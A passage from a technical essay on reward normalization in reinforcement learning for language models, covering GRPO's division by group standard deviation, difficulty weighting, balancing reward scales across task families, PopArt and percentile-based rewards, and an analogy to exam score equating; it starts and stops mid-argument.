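Bay and Yearick call a group *silent* if all its answers are right or all are wrong. Its centered rewards are all zero, so neither GRPO nor Dr. GRPO learns anything from it. The probability of a silent group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

In a group of eight responses, the chance that all succeed or all fail, which leaves no training signal, is 66% at a success rate of 5% and 0.8% at a success rate of 50%. Hou's one-billion-parameter model solved 0.08% of its mathematics problems without examples in the prompt, so over 99% of its groups would have produced no signal. Adding three worked examples raised its success rate to 18.3%, and about 80% of groups then produced a signal.

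Bay and Yearick estimated how common silent groups might be on Big-Math, a dataset of 215,608 mathematics problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had attempted 64 times each. They calculated that 44% of groups would be silent at a group size of 8, and 17% at a group size of 64. The model had solved 11% of the problems either every time or never. Larger groups wouldn't help with any of these problems for which its true success rate is exactly 100% or 0%.

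Larger groups also have a drawback. If the number of responses per update is fixed, larger groups mean fewer prompts, which makes the gradient noisier when prompts pull the policy in different directions. Gong and colleagues show that the best group size depends on how variation between prompts compares with variation within them, and that it can change during training.

Bay and Yearick also estimated how the division changes the share of the total update size that comes from different prompts in Big-Math. In the large-group limit, prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% account for 13.9% of the total without the division and 24.7% with it. The share from prompts with success rates between 40% and 60% falls from 22.8% to 17.5%. These figures assume that v₊ − v₋ is equally large on every prompt. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share from prompts below 10% or above 90% rose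 only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

### The dispute over difficulty

Liu and colleagues call the extra weight on extreme prompts a *question-level difficulty bias*, and it is a bias if the goal is the highest average success rate. Suppose a change to the policy raises the success rate on one prompt from 5% to 6% and lowers it on another from 50% to 48%. The average falls, but 2 arcsin √p rises by 0.044 on the first prompt and falls by 0.040 on the second, so in the large-group limit GRPO favors the change.

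By Liu and colleagues' criterion, Dr. GRPO treats all prompts alike, because its objective gives the same weight to an equal improvement in the success rate on any prompt. *DisCO* (2025) objects that Dr. GRPO also has a difficulty bias, because it multiplies each prompt's contribution by p(1 − p), which is small for hard and easy prompts. But this factor describes the size of the update, which is naturally small when nearly all the answers have the same result. A developer may still want larger updates from hard prompts, but that means choosing a different objective.

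Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any transformation of the success rate to the success rate itself, but they don't consider the arcsine transformation wrong. A policy that could solve every problem would maximize both objectives. For a policy that can't, they expect the better objective to depend on the task, and they don't recommend one.

Defenders of the division argue that hard prompts need the extra weight. Bay and Yearick's simulation had 6,000 prompts, each with its own one-parameter policy and a starting success rate drawn from Big-Math. After 150 steps, the average success rate on the hardest quarter was 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. This shows that the division can speed up learning on hard prompts. It doesn't test whether that benefit outweighs any harm to other prompts, because with separate policies, improving on one prompt can't hurt another. Dividing by σ, which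 is at most 0.5, also makes every update at least twice as large, so part of the gain may come from bigger steps.

Dividing by the standard deviation is a poor way to emphasize hard prompts because it favors easy prompts just as much. Thrampoulidis and colleagues describe a more direct method, which multiplies the GRPO advantages by 1 − p, where p is the prompt's success rate. This gives weights of 4.36, 1.00 and 0.23 at success rates of 5%, 50% and 95%, so training concentrates on problems that the policy usually gets wrong.

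Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, argue that group-based methods underweight right answers to hard prompts. They consider only groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If the true success rate is 5%, such a group of eight averages about 15%, because at least one answer must be right. The baseline is therefore too high, and a right answer has an average centered reward of 0.83 instead of 0.95. On easy prompts, wrong answers get too small a penalty for the same reason. Yang and colleagues also prove that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove this bias.

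The paper acknowledges that the baseline is unbiased if we also count groups whose responses all receive the same reward. The drop from 0.95 to 0.83 is a factor of 7/8, which comes entirely from including a response's own reward in the mean. The proposed remedy tracks the model's recent success rate and gives more weight to prompts that are hard by that standard. Adding it to GRPO and its variants improved results on five mathematics benchmarks. This improvement is better evidence that extra weight on hard prompts can help than that the usual advantages are wrong.

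### Comparisons on language models

Liu and colleagues' own experiments don't settle the dispute. Dr. GRPO removes both the division by the standard deviation and a division by response length, which had reduced the penalty per word for long wrong answers. In their comparison, Dr. GRPO kept reasoning performance about the same and made wrong answers much shorter. The shorter answers probably come from removing the length division, so the experiment provides little evidence about difficulty weights.

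More direct comparisons have found small differences. *Magistral* (2025) compared dividing by each prompt's standard deviation, normalizing over a small batch of prompts, and not normalizing the advantages. It found no significant difference in test performance or in the growth of response length. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compared similar options and chose to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which was only marginally better.

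Hou trained a one-billion-parameter model for 80 steps on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Four variants of GRPO had average accuracies between 49.7% and 53.7%. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% in its two runs, and standard GRPO reached 52.6% in its single run. Two runs of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points, so the experiment can't show which method is better. Each group had eight responses, and at that size the division changes the relative weights only modestly.

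In theory, the division also speeds up learning. Ge and Liang (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, prove that, under mild conditions, GRPO converges faster with normalization than without it. In their account, the division adapts the step size to how sharply the gradient changes on each prompt. The benefit requires prompts that differ in this respect. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the normalization schemes were statistically indistinguishable.

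### Graded rewards and tiny differences

With right-or-wrong rewards, the responses in a group either all score the same and contribute no gradient, or differ in correctness. Graded rewards can differ by trivial amounts, and dividing by the group's standard deviation makes these differences as large as important ones. Suppose 15 responses score 0.50 and one scores 0.51. The best response gets an advantage of 3.87, the same as if it had scored 1 and the others 0. If the 0.01 difference is an error by the judge, the policy is trained on that error as strongly as on a real difference in correctness.

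*CUA-Gym* (2026), a project that trains models to operate computers, centers its rewards but does not divide them by the standard deviation. The rewards range from 0 to 1 and give partial credit, with 16 responses per prompt. The paper argues that these rewards already have a fixed scale and that the division amplifies noise when the responses to a prompt get nearly equal rewards. It used centered rewards to train models of up to 397 billion parameters.

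*EFRame* (2025) describes a similar problem with rewards that combine correctness with a minor term, such as a small bonus for brevity. When all the answers in a group are wrong, centering removes the correctness term and leaves only differences in the bonus. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then enlarges those differences, and the policy learns to give shorter wrong answers. With centering alone, the bonus would still affect the update, but only at its original small size.

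### Overconfidence when outcomes are random

The division is most clearly harmful when the correct answer depends on chance. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. On average, this reward is highest when the model reports the true probability.

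Suppose the true probability of a yes is 70% and a group contains predictions of 60%, 70% and 80%. All three are scored on the same random outcome. The standard deviation of their rewards is 0.12 if the outcome is yes and 0.28 if it is no. Dividing by these numbers shrinks the penalty for overconfidence after a no relative to the reward for confidence after a yes. The table shows each prediction's advantage, averaged over both outcomes.

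| Prediction | Centered only | Centered and divided |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.005 | −0.53 |
| 70% | 0.017 | 0.08 |
| 80% | −0.012 | 0.45 |

Centering alone favors the correct prediction, but dividing by the standard deviation as well favors a prediction of 80%. The policy then shifts towards higher predictions, which further widens the gap between the two standard deviations. Because the standard deviation depends on the random outcome, dividing by it changes which response has the highest average advantage, as a distortion in shape can, as well as changing the prompt's weight.

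Bereket and Leskovec first tested this with simulated questions whose true probabilities they knew. After training with GRPO, the model predicted 1% whenever the true probability was below 50%, and 99% whenever it was above. They then trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to predict the results of real gene-editing experiments, and measured its calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

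| Method | Calibration error, simulation | Calibration error, gene editing |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| Leave-one-out baseline | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

Accuracy hardly changed, because it depends only on whether a prediction falls on the right side of 50%. On the gene-editing task, it was 67% with the division and 68% without.

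## Reward scales that differ between task families

Developers often train one model on several task families at once, each with its own kind of reward. Per-prompt normalization removes differences in units between families, but it also distorts the weights of easy and hard prompts. Developers who drop it for that reason need another way to stop one family from dominating training.

### Nine kinds of reward in one training run

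*GoLongRL* (Lv, Mei and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to work with long documents. Its 22,965 prompts fall into nine task families, each with a different reward.

| Reward | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Exact match with the reference answer | 34.4% |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 29.6% |
| Token F1 (shared words) | 15.1% |
| Mathematical check of the answer | 13.3% |
| Overlap with a reference table | 4.1% |
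| Substring match | 1.6% |
| Share of pairs in the right order | 0.8% |
| Ranking quality (NDCG) | 0.5% |
| Summary overlap (ROUGE-L) | 0.5% |

Exact match gives only 0 or 1. Token F1 gives partial credit, so a four-word answer that shares three words with a six-word reference scores 0.60. NDCG compares a ranking with the ideal one and gives the top positions more weight. If three documents have relevance grades of 3, 2 and 1, even the worst order scores 0.79. Overlap measures divide the intersection of the response and the reference by their union, so a box of the right size shifted sideways by half its width scores 0.33. *MedGRPO* (Su, Choudhuri et al., 2025) combined overlap scores of this kind with an AI judge's ratings from 1 to 5 to train a model on medical videos.

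To see how one family can dominate, we can write the gradient of a mixed batch as Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PAC*, do:

g = Σᵢ pᵢ gᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of prompts from family i and gᵢ is that family's average gradient. Lv and colleagues show that, with centered rewards, the size of gᵢ has an upper limit that grows with the spread of rewards within each prompt. Their argument assumes that ∇log π is about equally large in all families.

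Suppose a policy gets half of its exact-match answers right, so those rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, while its ranking rewards have a standard deviation of 0.05. With equal numbers of prompts, the exact-match family can produce updates ten times as large. Training will probably make a change to the policy that helps with exact-match answers even if it harms rankings.

Among rewards between 0 and 1 with the same mean, those that are always 0 or 1 have the largest possible variance. Graded rewards such as F1 can therefore vary less than right-or-wrong ones, although Lv and colleagues expect them to vary more. Measuring which family dominates is safer than inferring it from the type of reward.

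One measure of the imbalance between task families is how much the average size of the advantages varies from family to family. Across nine families, the standard deviation of these averages was 54% of their mean with centered rewards and 34% with GRPO. Some imbalance remains under GRPO, probably because some families have more groups in which all or nearly all responses get the same reward, and the advantages in such groups are zero or small on average.

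### Reward clipping and PopArt

Researchers met the same problem when they trained agents on Atari video games, whose point systems differ enormously. The DQN algorithm (2015) clipped all rewards to the range from −1 to 1. This let one set of training settings work for many games, but it also changed the goal. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) points out that a clipped agent in Ms. Pac-Man gets the same reward for a pellet worth 25 points as for a ghost worth up to 1,600. The agent therefore learns to maximize how often it scores rather than its total points.

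*PopArt* instead leaves the rewards unchanged and normalizes the *value targets*, the estimates of total future reward that the agent learns to predict. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets, and the network predicts (target − μ)/σ. Whenever μ and σ change, PopArt adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in game points stay the same. For example, if μ is 100 and σ is 10, an output of 2 means 120 points. If μ rises to 110 and σ to 20, the adjusted output is 0.5, which still means 120 points.

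With raw rewards, typical gradient sizes varied between games by a factor of more than a million. Clipping reduced this factor to almost 10,000, and PopArt reduced it to less than 100. Each game had its own agent in this study, and PopArt did at least as well as clipping on 32 of 57 games. Its Ms. Pac-Man agent learned to hunt ghosts. But in Time Pilot, the PopArt agent went after a mothership worth many points and scored lower than the clipped agent, which shot at anything that moved. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to both agents' short planning horizon.

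Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, then trained a single agent on all 57 games, with a separate μᵢ and σᵢ for each. If G is the total reward that follows an action and vᵢ is the agent's prediction of it, the advantage becomes

(G − vᵢ)/σᵢ,

so every game's advantages are in units of that game's own spread. Fixed constants would not have worked, because the spread also depends on how often rewards occur and on how good the agent has become.

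PopArt raised the median human-normalized score from 59.7% to 110.7% with clipped rewards, and from 0.3% to 107.0% without clipping. PopArt also gives the network a separate value output for each game, which might have helped by itself. To test this, Hessel and colleagues trained an agent with the separate outputs but no normalization. It did slightly worse than the original agent, so the improvement came from the normalization.

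### Dividing by the spread of a batch or a family

For language models, the simplest option is to divide all advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch, as *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* does. This controls the overall size of the update but doesn't change the families' scales relative to each other. If two equally large families have centered rewards with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.1, the batch's standard deviation is 0.29. Dividing by it gives standard deviations of 1.37 and 0.34, and the first is still four times the second.

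Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTRL*, calculate the statistics separately for each family. They trained one model on five interactive tasks: household chores in a text game, database queries, searches of a knowledge graph, operating-system commands and online shopping. Their method collects the advantages of all *tokens*, the word pieces that make up the responses, from one task in the current batch. It then computes

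(A − μᵢ)/σᵢ,

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that collection. Each task's advantages then have a standard deviation of 1. Because the calculation counts tokens, long responses influence μᵢ and σᵢ more than short ones.

The ablation, which removes parts of the method to see what each contributes, doesn't establish how much the normalization helped. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the full method had an average success rate of 65.0%. The rate was 60.7% without cross-policy sampling, in which older versions of the model choose some of the actions, and 59.4% without the normalization. It is unclear whether the run without normalization still used cross-policy sampling. The normalization added 5.6 points if it did, but only 1.3 if it didn't.

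Equal spreads don't make tasks progress equally fast. In *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined training with Zhang and colleagues' method. On some tasks the policy soon became almost deterministic, while on others it kept trying different actions for much longer. They also saw bursts of randomness late in training, which they suggest occurred because updates for the slower tasks disturbed what the model had already learned on the faster ones.

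### Pooled and within-prompt spread

The spread of a family's rewards can be measured in two ways. The *pooled* standard deviation is computed over all the rewards in the family together. The *within-prompt* standard deviation measures only how far rewards lie from the mean of their own prompt. According to Lv and colleagues, an earlier training method, QwenLong-L1.5, uses the pooled standard deviation for each task type.

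Suppose two families use the same reward, and each has two prompts with four responses. Family 1 has one easy prompt and one hard prompt, and family 2 has two prompts of medium difficulty.

| | Family 1 | Family 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards on the first prompt | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 |
| Rewards on the second prompt | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 |
| Pooled standard deviation | 0.31 | 0.07 |
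| Within-prompt standard deviation | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Best response's advantage, pooled | 0.32 | 1.41 |
| Best response's advantage, within-prompt | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The best response to each prompt scores 0.1 above that prompt's mean in both families, so their reward scales are the same. But the pooled standard deviation of family 1 also includes the gap between its easy and hard prompts, and dividing by it makes the family's advantages less than a quarter as large as those of family 2. The gap should not affect the divisor, because centering has already removed it from the advantages. Zhang and colleagues pool the advantages instead of the rewards, which avoids the error if the advantages are first centered within each prompt.

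Lv and colleagues use the within-prompt version. Their divisor for a family with n prompts in the batch is the root mean square of the prompts' standard deviations:

σ_family = √((σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²)/n).

All prompts in a family share this divisor, so an evenly split group still has larger advantages than a nearly unanimous one. With this method, the variation in average advantage size between the nine families fell to 18%. That is close to what the formula guarantees, so it confirms that the calculation works but is weak evidence about whether the model learns better.

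The within-prompt spread can still depend on difficulty. With pass-or-fail rewards, the success rate determines the spread. If a policy solves every prompt in one family 50% of the time and every prompt in another 95% of the time, the spreads are 0.50 and 0.22. Dividing by the spread then scales up the second family's rewards 2.3 times as much as the first's, although both checkers use the same scale. The method therefore still has a difficulty bias between families, even though it avoids one between prompts of the same family.

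A small family's spread is also hard to estimate from a single batch. In a batch of 128 prompts, the ranking and summary families each average fewer than one prompt. When a prompt is the only one from its family, the family's spread is the prompt's own spread, so the method does the same as GRPO. A running average over many batches, like PopArt's, would be more stable.

The full method, *TMN-Reweight*, has a second step that weights advantages by prompt difficulty. It estimates a pass rate p̂ for each prompt, sets w = e^(0.5 − p̂), and multiplies positive advantages by w and negative ones by 1/w. At a pass rate of 25%, for example, good responses count 28% more and bad ones 22% less.

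A 4-billion-parameter model trained with TMN-Reweight averaged 63.0 on six long-document benchmarks, compared with 62.2 for GRPO on the same data. Nearly all of the gain comes from CorpusQA, where the score rose from 65.1 to 69.6, while the changes on the other five benchmarks almost cancel out. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the normalization, because no run used it without the reweighting. The result also depends on a setting that determines how much the pass-rate estimate relies on the individual prompt. Two of the four values tested gave averages below GRPO's, at 61.3 and 61.5. The choice of training data mattered far more, since GRPO alone raised the average from 53.0 to 62.2.

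### Giving every median the same reward

Su and colleagues transform the rewards themselves before GRPO calculates the advantages. They trained on medical videos from several datasets, with tasks such as locating surgical instruments, finding when an action happens and writing captions. On the instrument task, the median overlap with the correct location was about 0.5 on a dataset called CoPESD, but only 0.12 on EgoSurgery. For each combination of dataset and task, they convert a raw score x to

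r = 1 / (1 + e^(−3(x − median)/IQR)),

where IQR is the *interquartile range*, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. They took the median and IQR from the outputs of the model as it was before reinforcement learning. A median response gets a reward of 0.5 on every dataset, a property that the paper calls "median fairness".

Suppose the IQR is 0.30 on CoPESD and 0.12 on EgoSurgery. An overlap of 0.30 then earns a reward of 0.12 on CoPESD and 0.99 on EgoSurgery. This scale adjusts for difficulty, using the starting model as the reference policy. It gives a weak median on a hard dataset the same reward as a strong median on an easy one, but nothing in the data shows that the two are equally good.

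A low median can mean that the task is hard or that the reference policy is weak at it, and one policy's scores aren't enough to tell which. Su and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the same data before reinforcement learning. The older model, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 0.177 at locating instruments and 0.142 at finding when actions happen. The newer one, with 4 billion, averaged 0.133 and 0.465. Finding actions therefore looks slightly harder than locating instruments if the older model is the reference, but much easier if the newer one is.

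Equal medians are also unlikely to matter for training, because the method still uses GRPO's per-prompt normalization, so only the curve's shape can affect the advantages. With the assumed IQR for CoPESD, overlaps of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 become rewards of 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73, but the advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22 with or without the curve.

Removing the curve had a large effect. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model. The reinforcement learning tasks did not include the safety check, which assesses whether a surgeon has exposed the right structures before cutting.

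| Task | Before reinforcement learning | With the curve | Without the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating instruments (overlap) | 0.177 | 0.202 | 0.010 |
| Finding actions in time (overlap) | 0.142 | 0.216 | 0.004 |
| Safety check (accuracy) | 0.894 | 0.896 | 0.020 |
| Video summaries (1 to 5) | 3.60 | 4.18 | 3.81 |
| Captions for a region (1 to 5) | 2.76 | 3.44 | 3.47 |

This ablation removes only the reward normalization, so it isolates the effect of normalization better than the TMN-Reweight and *AGENTRL* ablations do. Su and colleagues attribute the collapse to large differences in reward size between datasets, which they say left some tasks under-optimized. But GRPO cancels such differences, so this explanation is probably wrong or at least incomplete.

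Another possible cause is the penalty for badly formatted answers. For the two overlap tasks, the method multiplies the reward by 0.4 if a program can't read the answer. If the raw overlap is 0, the reward is 0 in any format, so the model has no reason to keep to the valid one. The curve never reaches 0, so a valid format always earns more. With a median and IQR of 0.12, an overlap of 0 earns 0.05 in a valid format and 0.02 in an invalid one, and GRPO enlarges this difference. Losing the format would explain why free-text captioning held up while most tasks with structured answers collapsed, though accuracy at grading surgeons' skill also held up. If this is right, the curve helped by changing how two parts of the reward combine, and a separate bonus for valid formatting might have worked as well.

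### How much each family should count

Even when the spreads match perfectly, each family's influence also depends on its share of prompts, pᵢ. Lv and colleagues sample prompts in proportion to the size of each family, so exact match supplies 66 times as many prompts as summaries. Zhang and colleagues repeat the smaller datasets until all five tasks appear equally often. Hessel and colleagues wanted all games to have a similar impact, which makes sense if the goal is to play every game well. But a company whose users ask for code a hundred times as often as for poems may not want the two to have equal influence.

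The choice of scale can change which policy looks better. Suppose a change to the policy raises the average exact-match reward by 0.02 and lowers the average summary reward by 0.01, and the rewards have spreads of 0.4 and 0.1 respectively. The sum of the raw rewards rises by 0.01. Dividing each change by its family's spread gives a gain of 0.05 and a loss of 0.10, so the sum falls. If summaries then get a third of the weight of exact answers, the sum rises. More data would give more precise estimates of the spreads, but it wouldn't determine how much weight summaries should get relative to exact answers.

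Yu and colleagues give a task family more sampling weight when its advantages are large and its rewards have recently been rising. They include the second condition because large updates don't always lead to higher rewards. This is a sensible way to use a limited training budget, but it favors families in which the model improves quickly. The model may improve slowly on questions about drug interactions, for example, even if they matter more than anything else in the mixture.

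A developer can instead choose a weight wᵢ for each family, based on how often users need it, how serious a failure would be, or how much people would pay for a better answer, as in Whitfill and Slocum's valuations. Multiplying the family's centered rewards by wᵢ/(pᵢσᵢ), where σᵢ is its within-prompt spread, makes its influence roughly proportional to wᵢ. But giving summaries the same weight as exact match in Lv and colleagues' data would multiply the influence of each summary prompt by 66, and the model might overfit to 120 documents. Collecting more summaries would be the better way to give them that much weight.

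## Does per-prompt normalization amount to equating?

When an exam board gives two test forms to random halves of a large group, it can equate the forms by matching the means and standard deviations of the scores. GRPO uses the same formula to match these statistics across all the prompts in a batch, but that doesn't establish that the rewards are on a common scale. The board can attribute a difference in means to the forms because it knows that the two halves are equally able, whereas a developer doesn't know that the responses to two prompts are equally good.

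### The same formulas

After centering, scores on two prompts are equal if they are the same distance from their prompts' means, as in mean equating. If we also divide by the standard deviations, scores are equal if they are the same number of standard deviations from the mean, as in linear equating. We could also replace each score with its percentile among a reference policy's responses to the same prompt. Scores with the same percentile are then equal, as in equipercentile equating.

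| Treatment of the rewards | Linking method | Differences between prompts that it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Centering | mean | offset |
| Per-prompt normalization | linear | offset, unit |
| Percentile among reference responses | equipercentile | offset, unit, shape |

The responses that supply these statistics can come from the policy in training, as in GRPO, or from a fixed model. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (2024), an early example with a fixed model, scores several of the starting model's responses to each prompt before training and calculates a penalty for that prompt from their rewards.

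### Percentiles as rewards

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, worked out the percentile version in detail. They compare each response y to a prompt x with responses z that a fixed reference policy gives to the same prompt. Their *calibrated reward* is

C(x, y) = P[r(x, z) < r(x, y)] + ½ P[r(x, z) = r(x, y)],

the probability of beating a random reference response, with a tie counting as half a win. A response that beats 70 of 100 reference responses and ties with 10 has a calibrated reward of 0.75.

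The calibrated reward depends only on which of two responses to the same prompt scores higher. Any strictly increasing transformation of the raw rewards therefore leaves it unchanged, even if the transformation differs from prompt to prompt. If ties never occur, the reference policy's calibrated rewards are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 on every prompt.

In practice, Balashankar and colleagues draw K reference responses per prompt before training and count the wins and ties. With probability 1 − δ, none of the estimates for a given prompt is off by more than

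√(log(2/δ)/(2K)).

They used K = 100, which gives a margin of 0.14 at 95% confidence.

They trained a PaLM 2 model with PPO on this reward. For the same amount of change to the policy, the trained model beat the starting model more often than several competing methods did on helpfulness and harmlessness, and about as often on summaries. It also performed about as well as GRPO. The larger gains came from adapting the reward to how developers use the model. For example, if a system returns the best of four responses, the reward can be e^(10C), so that a rise in C from 0.9 to 1 adds 55 times as much reward as a rise from 0.5 to 0.6. With such transformations, best-of-four win rates were up to 3% higher than the best competing method's on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summaries. For harmlessness, where an attacker might pick the worst of several responses, the gain was up to 5%.

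All these results are win rates between responses to the same prompt, so they can't show whether a response that scores 0.9 on one prompt is as good as a response that scores 0.9 on another. Balashankar and colleagues also report that reward models are typically miscalibrated. They scored 100 reference responses to each of ten prompts and found that the scores didn't rise in proportion to the ranks, and that the size of the discrepancy varied between prompts. This confirms that the shape of the score distribution varies, but it doesn't show that the scores are wrong, because accurate scores would also cluster if most responses to a prompt were about equally good.

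Percentiles also discard the size of quality differences. Suppose 5% of the reference responses to a medical question are dangerous. A typical dangerous answer then has a calibrated reward of 0.025, the dullest safe answer has 0.05, and an average safe answer has 0.525. Moving from the dullest safe answer to an average one therefore raises the reward 19 times as much as moving from a typical dangerous answer to the dullest safe one.

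### Fixed references in later methods

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use percentiles to solve a different problem. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty contains a term Z(x), which sums over all possible responses. If raw rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and β is 0.1, estimating Z(x) takes about 10⁴⁰ samples. With percentiles, it is simply

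Z = β(e^(1/β) − 1)

on every prompt, because the reference rewards are uniform. Training can then use the reward of a single response instead of the difference between two. A given β also means the same in every task family, which is a real benefit of a common unit.

On LeetCode programming problems, this method raised the average share of tests passed from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for Direct Preference Optimization. In chat, it was among the best methods with a Llama model but had no clear advantage with a Mistral model.

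Matrenok and colleagues used only one reference response per prompt on one chat dataset and three on another. With a single reference, the estimated percentile is either 0 or 1, depending on whether the response scores higher than the reference. Good training results therefore don't require an accurate link between prompts. More references did help steadily when the training responses came from the reference model.

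*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimates percentiles with an AI judge that compares two responses at a time. A response's reward is proportional to its number of wins against a set of responses from a fixed policy. The paper calls these responses anchors, but unlike the anchors described earlier, their quality is unknown.

With an 8-billion-parameter judge, this reward gave a score of 39.4% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8% when the reward was the judge's stated probability of a win. Taking the majority of eight votes for each comparison raised the score to 41.3%. Counting wins within the policy's own group gave 38.7%, or 40.0% with voting, so the fixed reference added little on this benchmark. It also required more comparisons. Eight responses and eight references require 64 per prompt, or 512 with eight votes each, while comparing every pair in a group of eight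 takes 28.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained the policy with GRPO, which centers the win counts again. If all eight responses beat most of the references, the judge's win counts show that the group is good by the reference policy's standard, but centering removes this information before the update.

### Which premises hold

Benton and Carroll regard equating as largely solved when equivalent groups take the two test forms. Normalization appears to meet this condition, since the same policy answers every prompt. If the policy is the test-taker, its ability is the same on every prompt, so differences in mean reward must come from the prompts and how the reward source scores them. In that case, normalization gives a scale roughly adjusted for difficulty.

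Two of the five requirements for equating are much harder to meet than the others: the scores must measure the same construct, and they must be equally reliable. GRPO applies the same formula to a proof and a poem, although they call for different abilities. Unequal reliability also distorts the unit of the scale. Suppose the responses to two prompts vary equally in quality, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The judge makes no errors on one prompt, but its random errors on the other have a standard deviation of 0.2. The rewards then have standard deviations of 0.10 and about 0.22. A response whose quality is 0.1 above average gets an advantage of 1 on the reliable prompt but only about 0.45, on average, on the unreliable one.

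The link also changes whenever the policy does. When the policy's mean reward on a prompt is 0.5, a response with a reward of 0.6 has a centered score of 0.1. After the mean rises to 0.7, the same response's centered score is −0.1. The average centered score is zero at every step, so it can't show whether the policy has improved.

Freezing the reference policy stops this drift, but the policy's rewards may then rise far above the reference's. If the reference rewards are normally distributed, responses 2.5 and 3.5 standard deviations above their mean have percentiles of 99.4 and 99.98. With 100 reference responses, both usually score higher than at least 99, so the calibrated reward hardly distinguishes the two.

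The developer could switch to a stronger reference and link it to the old one, but each switch adds random error. *A Note on Sample Size* (Kolen, 2022) shows that a chain of three links between random groups of equal size has three times the error variance of a single link.

### The sampling error of a small group

Even if all the other premises held, a group of eight responses would give a very imprecise link. Suppose the rewards on both prompts have a standard deviation of σ. The mean of G independent rewards has a standard error of σ/√G. At the mean, the link depends on the difference between two such means, whose standard error is

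√(σ²/G + σ²/G) = σ√(2/G).

With eight responses this is σ√(1/4), or half a standard deviation. Further from the mean, errors in the two standard deviations also matter. For normally distributed rewards, a large-sample approximation gives a standard error of

σ√((2 + z²)/G)

at z standard deviations from the mean. With eight responses that is 0.61σ at one standard deviation and 0.87σ at two, so the link is least precise for the best and worst responses.

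Exam boards would consider eight scores per form far too few. Livingston and Kim's *An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Equating With Randomly Equivalent Groups* (2010) treated 50 to 400 test-takers per form as small samples that needed special study. In reinforcement learning, *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) notes that even industrial training often uses at most 16 responses per prompt. The table applies the formula for the error at the mean to these sample sizes.

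| Scores per prompt or form | Where the number comes from | Standard error at the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | a common GRPO group | 0.50σ |
| 16 | frequent upper limit in training | 0.35σ |
| 50 | Livingston and Kim's smallest samples | 0.20σ |
| 100 | Balashankar and colleagues' reference responses | 0.14σ |
| 400 | Livingston and Kim's largest samples | 0.07σ |
| 2,000 | Benton and Carroll's largest samples | 0.03σ |

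Kolen warns that equating error can be so large that it is better not to equate at all. With eight responses per prompt, centering adds more error than it removes if the true offsets of two prompts differ by less than 0.5σ.

Testing specialists sometimes work with very small groups. *An Alternative Data Collection Design for Equating With Very Small Samples* reports lower error with only 10 or 15 people when the same people take both forms. Separate responses from one policy don't have this advantage, because a response that beats the policy's average on prompt A by chance doesn't make an above-average response to prompt B any more likely.

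Extra assumptions can also make up for a lack of data. Livingston and Kim got the most accurate results at every sample size with *circle-arc equating*, which assumes that the lowest possible scores on the two forms correspond, as do the highest, and estimates only one point in between. For rewards, this would mean assuming that the minimum represents the same quality on every prompt, and that the maximum does too. Whether that is true is part of what a developer needs to find out.

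### The missing anchor

Sampling more responses reduces the chance error, but it doesn't reveal why two prompts have different means. Suppose the reward on each prompt is quality plus an offset. If m is the mean reward, Q is the mean quality of the responses and c is the offset, then

m_B − m_A = (Q_B − Q_A) + (c_B − c_A).

Centering removes the whole difference, as if Q_A and Q_B were equal. More responses per prompt would only give a more precise estimate of the sum of the two terms. Dividing by the standard deviation similarly assumes that any difference in spread is a difference in unit.

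Setting the mean to 50 at every sitting of an exam would cause the same problem. Kolen describes this procedure as an alternative to equating and explains its flaw with an exam held in February and August. If the August candidates are more able, a high converted score is harder to get in August, so a candidate who knows this should choose February. Responses correspond to test-takers, and the groups of responses to different prompts may differ in average quality. Centering therefore gives a response of the same quality a higher score if the policy usually answers its prompt badly.

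In the example of prompts A and B, the responses to A have qualities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, and the responses to B have qualities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, but both sets receive rewards of 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. Because the rewards are identical, centering, standardizing or taking percentiles within each prompt leaves the two prompts tied. A developer who keeps the four highest-scoring responses still gets an expected mean quality of 0.625.

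Now suppose the developer also has a weak reference response of quality 0.2 and a strong one of quality 0.8 for each prompt. Their rewards are 0.00 and 0.60 on A, and 0.55 and 0.85 on B. The two-point formula gives

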